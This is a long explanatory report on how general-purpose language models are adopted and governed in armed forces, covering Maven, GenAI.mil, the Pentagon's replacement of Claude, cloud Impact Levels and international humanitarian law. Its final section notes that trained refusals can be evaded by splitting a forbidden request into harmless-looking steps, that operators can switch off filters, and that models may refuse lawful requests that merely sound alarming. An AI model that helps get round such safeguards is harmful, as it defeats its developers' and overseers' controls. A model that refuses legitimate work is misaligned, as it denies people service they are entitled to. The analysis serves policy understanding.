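# General-purpose AI in armed forces and how it is governed

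## What is a general-purpose AI system, and how does it differ from an autonomous weapon?

A general-purpose AI system is software that performs many different tasks without being built for any one of them. Most such systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. Armed forces now use these systems for office work, intelligence analysis, planning and preparing strikes. An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some autonomous weapons contain no AI. Decision-support systems are a large class of software between the two. They gather or rank information, or recommend actions, while a person makes the formal decision. The laws, contracts and treaties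 that apply to a piece of military software depend heavily on which of these categories it belongs to.

### How one model does many jobs

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these numbers. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each wrong prediction to make the next one more accurate. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow users' instructions. Developers address this in post-training by training the model on chosen examples, rewarding outputs that people prefer and, for mathematics and code,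 rewarding answers that a program verifies as correct.

Little in this process limits the model to a particular use. A teacher enters a topic and an age group and gets a lesson plan. A doctor pastes in forty pages of notes and asks for a one-page summary. An intelligence analyst supplies two hundred field reports and asks which ten are most relevant to the movement of missile units. The model handles all three requests in the same way, by generating a probable continuation of the input text, fragment by fragment. Its training text included plenty of teaching material, medical writing and military prose, as well as many summaries and ranked lists, so it can apply patterns learned from one kind of document to the others.

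A language model's continuation of a text can be probable but false. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military systems, call every output of a language model a fabrication that often happens to be true. This wording is polemical, but it explains how a ranking of reports can look authoritative and still be wrong.

Developers turn a model into a product, called a system, by adding parts such as a chat window, filters and access to documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is the system around it. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, such as a web browser or a memory store, and set to run in a loop. The model writes out a next step, a program executes it, and the result comes back to the model as new text, until the task is done. An agent asked to find out which enemy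 units moved last week might query three databases, compare the answers and write a note, without anyone checking the steps in between. What an agent can affect depends on its tools. It can book a meeting if it has access to a calendar, and it could, in principle, assign an aircraft to a target if it has access to the software used for that.

### The assistant, the decision-support system and the weapon

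Militaries have a great deal of paperwork, which office assistants are meant to reduce. The US Department of Defense built GAMECHANGER to search its own regulations. The German armed forces use iFinder, which combines document search with a chatbot. A person reads the output and puts it into a memo or an email. Mistakes can still matter because, as Wood and colleagues point out, a model may replace a legal term with a near synonym that has a different legal meaning.

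Early decision-support systems, in the 1970s, relied on intricate hand-made decision trees, while newer ones learn from data. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study by Blanchard and Bruun (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sorts the systems' functions into describing a situation, forecasting how it may develop and recommending what to do. A system may do one or all of these. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the company Palantir for combining intelligence data and managing targets. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, explains how it works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone video. The user selects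 it, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the attack from the same screen.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) as one that selects a target and applies force to it by itself. After activation, its sensors measure features such as heat, shape, speed or radar signature, and it strikes when they match a stored "target profile". The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. Landmines fit this definition, as do the warship guns that shoot down incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until something matches. A drone that only navigates by itself does not fit, because the definition covers only autonomy in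 selecting targets and applying force to them.

### A suspected launcher, step by step

Armed forces organise attacks as a targeting cycle, in which they find, identify, approve, strike and assess a target. The training guide of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the cycle into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, the mission itself and an assessment. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list of buildings such as schools, a "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders for air units.

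A target that appears during operations goes through a quicker routine. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference page, lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a satellite image shows a long, eight-wheeled vehicle, possibly a missile launcher, beside a farm building.

| Step | Office assistant | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
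|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Drafts a request for more satellite time | Marks the vehicle in the image as a possible launcher | Idle |
| Fix | Summarises old reports on launchers in the district | Compares the image with radar, intercepted signals and earlier pictures, and gives coordinates | Idle |
| Track | Tidies the watch log | Follows the vehicle across drone feeds and alerts the operator when it moves | Idle |
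| Target | Looks up the regulation on who may approve the strike | Ranks the available weapons and estimates how many civilians are near; a commander decides | Idle while a commander decides to use it and sets its search area, duration and target profile |
| Engage | No part | Keeps the position up to date while a crew strikes on a person's order | Searches the area and strikes a vehicle that matches the profile |
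| Assess | Drafts the after-action report | Compares images from before and after and estimates the damage | No part |

The weapon does nothing for most of the cycle, then does its own limited finding, fixing and tracking in a few moments. If a second launcher, or something with the same outline, enters the search area first, the weapon attacks that instead of the vehicle in the photograph.

Suppose the vehicle is actually a mobile crane. An autonomous weapon that mistakes it for a launcher will destroy it unless someone intervenes in time. A decision-support system can make the same error, but that causes harm only if a person believes the label and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first risk direct and the second indirect. The indirect risk can still be large because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. Whether the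 person who approves such a strike exercises meaningful human control is a separate question.

In this case, an image-recognition model probably spots the vehicle, rather than the large language model. Developers often train image-recognition models for the specific task. According to CSIS, Maven's language models appear to answer questions that analysts ask in ordinary language and to look for patterns across thousands of detections made by other software. A former technology chief of the Maven programme also said they help analysts develop courses of action. For the launcher, the general-purpose model would therefore be used mainly at the "fix" and "target" steps.

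The columns of the table are roles, and one product can change roles. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator fires at the target the system has picked, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun use this example to argue that a system's category depends more on its configuration and orders than on anything intrinsic to the machine. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of model behaviour in simulated military crises, distinguishes chatbots that advise, systems that propose courses of action but cannot execute them, and agents with authority to act. The same language model could be used in all three. If someone connected an agent to a weapon and let it choose and strike targets on its own, the combination would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

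### Three duties in attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these tools. Three of its duties govern the decision to attack, and the launcher can illustrate them.

Under the principle of distinction, the parties to a conflict must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and attack only combatants and military objectives. A real launcher is an easy case because enemy weapons are military objectives by their nature. A farm truck is harder because, as ICRC lawyers explain, it becomes a lawful target if the enemy uses it to carry soldiers to the front, but only for as long as that use lasts.

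Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If the launcher stands beside an occupied block of flats, the commander has to weigh the expected harm to the residents against the advantage of destroying the launcher that day. That advantage is greater if the launcher is about to fire on a city than if it has broken down.

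Precaution means taking constant care to spare civilians and doing everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit the harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If the launcher is about to leave the village and waiting has few drawbacks, the commander may have to wait.

The ICRC holds that people must make these judgements and cannot delegate them to a machine. In a submission to the United Nations, it accepted that well-designed decision-support tools may reduce civilian harm, provided they support human decisions and do not replace them. Autonomous weapons make these judgements harder because the ICRC reads the law as requiring the user to judge, at the moment of activation, every strike that might follow, over the whole area and period of use. Governments disagree about when an "attack" legally begins, so not all of them accept that reading. The ICRC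 also wants a treaty that would confine these weapons to targets that are military by nature and to places without civilians. Such a treaty would allow an autonomous weapon to hunt launchers in an empty desert but not among inhabited farms.

### Why "dual use" fits badly

Dual-use goods serve both civilian and military purposes. For example, the same heavy truck chassis can carry a missile launcher or haul timber. An inspector can usually check such goods for something specific, such as a launch rail on the truck or a performance figure above some threshold.

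A general-purpose model offers much less to inspect. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a model Anthropic also sells to ordinary customers, onto classified US networks, and CSIS reports that Claude has powered Maven's language features. The civilian and military versions of such a model may share the same parameters and differ only in the documents the model can search, the tools it can call, the filters and the contract. Sometimes a developer also adjusts the parameters, though most of the system's ability can still come from the general model. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, supposedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law.

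A developer cannot easily remove a general-purpose system's military capabilities, because the skill it uses to rank field reports by relevance to missile units is the same one it uses to rank medical papers by relevance to a diagnosis. A purely commercial product can also serve a military purpose, even if no military version exists. In 2026 the Chinese company MizarVision published AI-processed satellite images of American bases. Defence Industry Europe's *MizarVision publishes AI-processed satellite imagery of U.S. military assets* reports that US intelligence officials believe Iran's Revolutionary Guard used the data to plan missile and drone attacks.

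### What the label "AI" hides

The term "military AI" is very broad. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on the subject includes autonomous weapons, decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis under it. Wood and colleagues examine such systems one at a time and find that an objection to one kind does not always apply to another. Face recognition raises concerns about bias and false matches. Software that transcribes intercepted radio traffic may flag a local expression as suspicious. A program that predicts when aircraft need maintenance may have learned too little from the worst failures, because a crash often destroys the data along with the aircraft. Wood and colleagues recommend avoiding the word "AI" in these debates as far as possible and naming the system instead. This helps but is not sufficient, because they deliberately set aside the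 circumstances of use, which can determine what kind of system it is, as the Patriot shows.

The confusion has affected rules. Public and diplomatic attention went first to autonomous weapons, which Blanchard and Bruun describe as a "clear, prominent and dramatic example" of military AI. Lawyers can also identify the moment when such a weapon applies force to a target that no person has chosen. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 concerns autonomy in weapons, as do the long-running talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. States extended those talks for another two years in November 2026, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. The ICRC paper on autonomous weapons expressly excludes decision-support systems.

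Most known military uses of language models lie earlier in the cycle or outside it. They include searching regulations, summarising reports, querying a target database and drafting options. Blanchard and Bruun found reports of decision-support systems nominating and prioritising targets, and of language models being developed for attack planning, but help with a commander's overall aims was still mostly an aspiration. A rule that applies only when a machine selects and strikes a target does not cover the ranking that put the farmyard vehicle on a commander's screen. The commander who acts on that ranking must still follow the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

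## How did armed forces come to adopt commercial AI models, and how widely are they used?

The Maven Smart System grew out of an image-recognition project that did not involve language models. In April 2017 the US Department of Defense set up a small team, soon known as Project Maven, to build software that would spot vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, because analysts could not watch all the footage. Google supplied some of the image recognition. After the press revealed its role in March 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the work, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would let the contract lapse the following year, and it published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work.

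By 2023 OpenAI's usage policy prohibited all military use of its models, and Meta's terms for its Llama models included a similar ban. In January 2024 OpenAI removed the blanket prohibition on "military and warfare", though it still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to US national-security agencies and their contractors. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone could already download its trained parameters, and Meta's decision mainly changed who had permission to use them. Palantir and Anthropic announced the arrangement for Claude on classified networks in the same month. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, and two of its executives argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI.

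The Pentagon had meanwhile been experimenting on a small scale. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima to look into the uses and risks of generative AI, and the services adopted their own chatbots, such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) describes these efforts as fragmented. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, Harper (2026) quotes a senior official, James Mazol, as saying that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office.

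### The American build-up

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI for contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The companies were to help it develop work processes for AI agents. The department may have spent less than the contracts allowed.

GenAI.mil, a portal that lets about three million service members, civilians and contractors use commercial models on their office computers, opened on 9 December 2025. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, certified the portal's tools for sensitive but unclassified information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to start using them at once and wrote, in a message that Joint Base San Antonio published, that AI "should be your teammate".

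On 9 January 2026 Hegseth turned this push into a strategy, in a six-page memo (Department of War, 2026) that calls for an "AI-first" force and launches seven projects. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to strikes, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours. Project Grant has the vaguer aim of making deterrence more dynamic. The other two are GenAI.mil, which Hegseth wants at every classification level, and Enterprise Agents, for office processes. Each project has a single leader, who reports progress monthly and had six months to produce a first demonstration.

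Much of the memo is about speed. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to get new models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. An office that refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. Contracts for AI services had to include an "any lawful use" clause within 180 days. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of models that do not quite do what people intend.

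GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks as well. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The official release, the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, also lists Oracle, for a total of eight. The agreements cover what the Pentagon calls Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Level 6 is for secret data and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

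OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok joined Gemini on the unclassified portal on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department had announced the ChatGPT deal in February, more than six months earlier (ExecutiveGov, *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). Hegseth's 30-day rule applies to new models, not new suppliers, but the delay gives some idea of how much slower the department usually moved than he wanted.

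### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon has since dropped only one of the four companies that won contracts in July 2025, Anthropic. On 27 February 2026, after the company refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk and set a six-month deadline for removing its products. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to replace it in classified settings, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Claude was then the only model cleared for classified operations, according to TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants*, and the US attack on Iran began the next day.

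The change was slow. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, expected it to take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other models. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff who went back to searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel, and programmers frustrated at losing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. One IT contractor complained that Grok often gave different answers to the same question. Some users delayed switching, hoping the two sides would settle. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

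By official accounts, the move went faster than that. On 10 September Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said it was about 90% complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and its users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. On 5 October, more than five weeks after Hegseth's deadline, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* carries the same statement.

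People familiar with the matter gave the BBC a different account, republished in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They said that the department was still using Claude the week before for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Michael may have been referring to Palantir's own contracts and not to everything users had connected to the platform, but taken at face value, the two accounts conflict. Michael did concede that relying on a single model had been a mistake. The Pentagon has responded by keeping several suppliers.

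### What people do with the tools

Most of the known use is paperwork. Soldiers and officials told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that they used GenAI.mil for emails, memos, award nominations, performance reviews and orders. An infantry corporal used it to write standing procedures for his company, and it covered points he had not thought of. A reservist had it draft 60-day training plans, which were fine but lacked proper doctrinal terms and contained some generic filler. Pentagon officials also say they use AI to generate reports for Congress (Hale, 2026), which matters for oversight because Congress relies on such reports to check what the department is doing.

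The newer models are intended for much the same work. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's business, who said that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and that much of it is routine document work in personnel, logistics and contracting. The department expects Grok to help with supply chains and market research for purchasing, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

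Maven has far fewer users, though their work is closer to the fighting. Mazol said it grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the services to make Maven a formal programme, with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. The department had already raised the contract's ceiling above $1 billion in 2025.

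Opinions of GenAI.mil vary widely, and some staff reacted badly to its launch. A pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on their screens, and people in one Army office wondered whether hackers had got in. An Air Force sergeant decided not to use the portal until someone explained which tasks it was for. A defence official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" because it did less than NIPRGPT, which the Department of War was shutting down. The same official objected to a default setting that let Gemini draw on stored web pages, calling it "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources. The department says this link to the web protects against invented answers.

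The people DefenseScoop interviewed also complained about training. Although the department had advertised free courses from the start, they had seen no formal training or full guide. By July 2026, a GenAI.mil task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents.

Some complaints continued after the launch. In September one official told Vincent that nobody on the team could bring in a piece of work without running it through AI at least once. Another, who paid for Claude at home, reported getting as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not access this official's inbox or connect to other software. These are anonymous personal accounts, not measurements, but the second illustrates how little a model's abilities help when it cannot connect to the systems around it.

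### Access, use and benefit

About three million people have access to GenAI.mil, but counts of its users vary by official and by the definition of "user". The number of people who had used it at least once reached 1.1 million within two months, according to DefenseScoop, and 1.3 million by May. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) put the number at 1.7 million in early July, and officials still gave that figure in late September. Growth therefore seems to have slowed sharply over the summer, unless officials were repeating an old figure.

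Regular use is lower. Mazol estimated in September that about half a million people used generative AI nearly every day. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million "daily users" in June, which is hard to believe given Mazol's estimate. That figure was probably the running total, mislabeled. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes its even larger figure to a top official. A service cannot have more users in one week than in its whole existence, so the weekly figure and the 1.7 million total cannot both be right if they count the same thing.

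The Pentagon has also said that GenAI.mil received "tens of millions" of prompts in its first five months, TAG24 reported. Even 99 million prompts from 1.3 million people would average fewer than four per person per week. If a minority used it every day, many of the others can have done little more than try it.

The counts of agents are even less precise. Officials spoke of 100,000 in April, hundreds of thousands in May and more than 100,000 in July. Yet the official who preferred Claude at home complained of being unable to build any agents on GenAI.mil. "Agent" may mean anything from a saved set of instructions to software that works through a task by itself.

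None of this measures how much the tool helps. To measure that, the department would have to compare similar tasks done with and without it, counting both the time people save and the time they spend correcting its mistakes. In his January memo, Hegseth ordered measures of both usage and "mission impact", and wanted future funding to depend mainly on them. The department has since publicised many usage figures but does not appear to have published an evaluation of impact. James Purtilo, a commentator in ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon's New Gemini-Powered AI Tool Rolls Out of the Gate* (2025), warned at the launch that it would be a missed opportunity if nobody studied the effects in detail, since few businesses that have adopted AI have got the value they were promised.

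For Maven, Stanley points to the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in 38 days of the war with Iran. That count doesn't show how many targets the same forces would have struck without the software, or whether the targets they did strike were the right ones.

The department is short of computing power. "We don't have the capacity," Stanley said in September, Harper reported, and he wanted the department to match the size of each model to its task. Without a measure of benefit, it is difficult to decide which tasks should get the largest models. The shortage is worse for classified work because the department cannot train models on secret data in commercial data centres. It has asked Congress to fund government-owned centres under a programme called AI Arsenal.

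### A new name and a planned command

In the autumn of 2026, the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office, following a September order by President Trump that federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The office's programmes, including Maven, continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov.

The second is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September to speed up the adoption of drones and other robotic systems, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command alone, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the special buying powers Hegseth wants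 may need new legislation. A memo of 3 December calls for choosing a nominee by early January. Support in the annual defence bill looked "tenuous" that week, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### Other armed forces

Many American allies have turned to the same few American companies. In March 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its operations. NATO says that the system includes language models and that the purchase took six months from the first statement of requirements, which is very fast for the alliance. Some allies also use Maven to share intelligence with the United States, according to MyJoyOnline. In September 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir on AI for planning and targeting, and said the work could be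 worth up to £750 million over five years.

In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that develops language models. The ministry's AI agency oversees the agreement, and the models run on French infrastructure, so the forces depend less on a foreign supplier. Germany's known use is more administrative, such as the iFinder document search. In 2025 the company that runs the German forces' IT also ordered a Google cloud service that runs without a connection to the public internet.

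Israel adopted commercial models during a war. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen by March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023, though that earlier level may have been very low. The military used the models partly to transcribe and translate intercepted communications.

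Ukraine has used Palantir's software since 2022, alongside its own system, Delta, which shows drone video, satellite images and reports from the front on one map. The AI that Ukraine's defence ministry has described in Delta is mainly image recognition that finds vehicles in drone footage. The Pentagon gave Project Maven much the same task in 2017.

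## How does a language model work inside a military system?

A language model on a military network is a large file of parameters on a server. The file does not contain last night's reports, and the model cannot open a database or task an aircraft by itself. Other software has to find the relevant documents, pass them to the model as text, and use the model's output. Whether the system works as an office assistant or a targeting tool depends mostly on this surrounding software.

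### From the screen to the server

Suppose an analyst wants to know which of last week's reports mention missile launchers near a certain village. The analyst types the question into an interface. On GenAI.mil, the interface is a chat window much like the commercial one. When the military edition of ChatGPT launched, Vincent reported that it offered chat, files, projects and custom assistants. The Maven Smart System has a map-based display.

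A retrieval program then looks for relevant documents. Typically, it has already cut the reports into short passages and converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest. Before the model receives any text, the program also has to leave out anything the analyst isn't cleared to see, because a passage in the model's input can turn up in the answer even if the model is instructed to keep it secret. CSIS describes Maven's data sources and tools in some detail, but not how the platform enforces clearances.

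Access is harder to control when a model is trained on secret documents, because nobody can filter its parameters by clearance. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says the department will customise commercial models with its own data. If that involves further training, everyone who uses the resulting models may need clearance for everything in the training data.

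Some questions can't be answered from documents alone. To count launcher detections since Monday, for example, the model has to write a database query for another program to run. It can use only the databases that someone has connected to it. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

The model runs on servers in a government-approved cloud and writes its answer from the question, the passages and the query results. A log should record all of these and the model version. An investigator cannot reconstruct what happened from the question alone, because the same question may get a different answer the next day.

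### Impact Levels 5, 6 and 7

The Pentagon gives each cloud service an Impact Level according to how sensitive its data may be. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's shared networks, sets out the requirements in its public *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

Level 5 is for unclassified information that is not public and needs extra protection, including unclassified data from national security systems. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok run at this level on GenAI.mil. Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. Users reach it through SIPRNet, the department's secret network. The provider must keep the whole Level 6 infrastructure separate from its other services, but DISA expects the service to be an exact or close copy of what commercial customers get. The guide does not cover anything above Secret, and other Pentagon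 policies set the requirements for Level 7, which is for the most highly classified systems.

These levels concern the protection of data. A model that invents half its answers could, in principle, meet the requirements for Level 6.

Approval takes two steps. DISA first authorises a service to hold data at a given level. The official responsible for the military system that will use the service must then accept the remaining risk. A company that runs its software on another company's approved cloud inherits part of that cloud's approval, but its own product still needs authorisation. The military customer's share of the security work depends on what it rents. Under DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the provider of a finished application secures nearly all of it, while a customer that rents only servers must secure the operating system and applications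 itself. Stanley said the whole process, from the first call for proposals to permission to operate, could take 18 months.

Claude reached the classified networks before its main competitors partly because of Amazon's position as a cloud supplier to the Pentagon. A defence official quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) said Claude was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the Pentagon's main cloud programme. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud, and xAI worked with Oracle.

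### How Maven divides the work

Maven's image-recognition models label possible targets, and analysts check the labels. A separate recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike a chosen target. The language models work on text, through a layer that Palantir calls its Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS, which reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, describes several of its tools. Maven Threads answers questions about documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's data and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build functions around a language model without writing code. Another feature helps staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies.

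The language model receives the image-recognition model's detections as text. Each detection might be a line in a database, with an object type, a place and a time. An analyst can then ask in plain English which launchers have moved towards the coast since Monday, and the language model searches thousands of these lines for a pattern. In this arrangement it never receives the images, so if the image-recognition model has labelled a crane as a launcher, the language model will repeat the error in a fluent summary.

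Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, and had no connection to weapons. Palantir says that people select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). But a Maven user can order a strike from the same platform. A choice about which tools the language model may call keeps it from using that function, and the people who configure the software could change that choice.

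Maven now extends well beyond targeting. Stanley said in September 2026 that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and that the department was adding data on logistics, force readiness and budgets. The war with Iran had shown that planners needed a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. Commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked.

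In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. However, an exercise is easier than a war, and language models probably contributed little to the result, because Palantir announced Claude's arrival on classified networks only in November 2024. CSIS cites an anonymous official who credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. None of these figures measures how often the targets were correct.

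### One planning request, from question to choice

Armed forces publish little about how their planning software works, but a research paper gives a clearer account. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes how software could produce and compare "courses of action", the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Park works for South Korea's defence ministry. The paper proposes an architecture and does not report a working system or a trial.

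In a simplified example from Park and colleagues, a battalion has to take a hill and a road. The request begins with an order from a higher headquarters, in a standard form that covers the situation, the mission, its execution, supplies and communications. A language model extracts the assigned task, its purpose and constraints such as a river. It also lists tasks the order only implies, such as securing the route to the hill. Park and colleagues think this step needs the most precision, because a mistake is likely to produce flawed plans.

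The software then retrieves maps, weather data and reports on the enemy, and combines them into a single picture. It starts with the enemy's doctrine, which may put command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills, and fits that pattern to the terrain and the units observers have found. A generative model estimates where the remaining units are. The map marks observed units with solid lines and estimated units with dashed lines. If a later summary drops that distinction, readers can mistake an estimated enemy company for an observed one.

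The software generates several plans from this picture and a list of the battalion's own forces. Park and colleagues write that current AI can generate every possible option if it has good data. They report no test of this claim, and it is hard to believe except for a very simple battle, because routes, timings and groupings of units can be combined in an enormous number of ways.

A simulation then plays each plan against the enemy's most likely plan. Existing simulations follow hand-written rules. Park and colleagues want to replace them with models trained on doctrine, historical battles and plans judged best in tactical discussions. The software compares the plans by their probability of success, expected damage and reliability. The top-ranked plan could still fail badly if the enemy does something less likely. A figure such as "70% chance of success" is only as reliable as the simulation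 that produced it, and there are few real battles to check it against.

Finally, the software recommends one of its plans and explains where each gains or loses its advantage. The commander chooses, but only from the software's plans unless the staff write others.

Parts of this sequence are in use. Maven's users can search and summarise documents, and its algorithm ranks the means of attack. Palantir's documents also list "AI-enabled deliberate planning" among Maven's basic capabilities, but don't show how it works. In 2023 Palantir demonstrated an assistant that proposed plans, but only as an illustration of future features. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present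 commanders with options. The Pentagon has promised to test Agent Network rigorously during development and fielding. None of these examples amounts to the full sequence with AI-run war games.

### Where limits can sit

A company or an armed force can restrict a model in several places, and a closed network affects each of them differently.

| Place | Who controls it | On a closed network |
|---|---|---|
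| Contract | The company and the department | Still binds both, but the company depends on the department to learn of a breach |
| Usage policy | The company | Binds the department only if the contract includes it |
| Trained refusals | The company, during training | Stay in the parameters until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Filters on questions and answers | Whoever runs the software around the model | The operator can adjust them or switch them off |
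| Monitoring of logs | The customer | Only people with access to the network can read them |

Suppose an analyst asks a model to find patterns in a large set of phone records. A contract can forbid mass surveillance of Americans, but the model receives only a table of numbers and a request. It usually cannot tell whose records they are or whether a court has approved the search. The department knows the purpose of the search but may not want the contract to limit it. A model trained to refuse forbidden requests responds to the text it receives, so it can refuse a lawful request that sounds alarming and carry out a forbidden one that someone has split into steps that look harmless.

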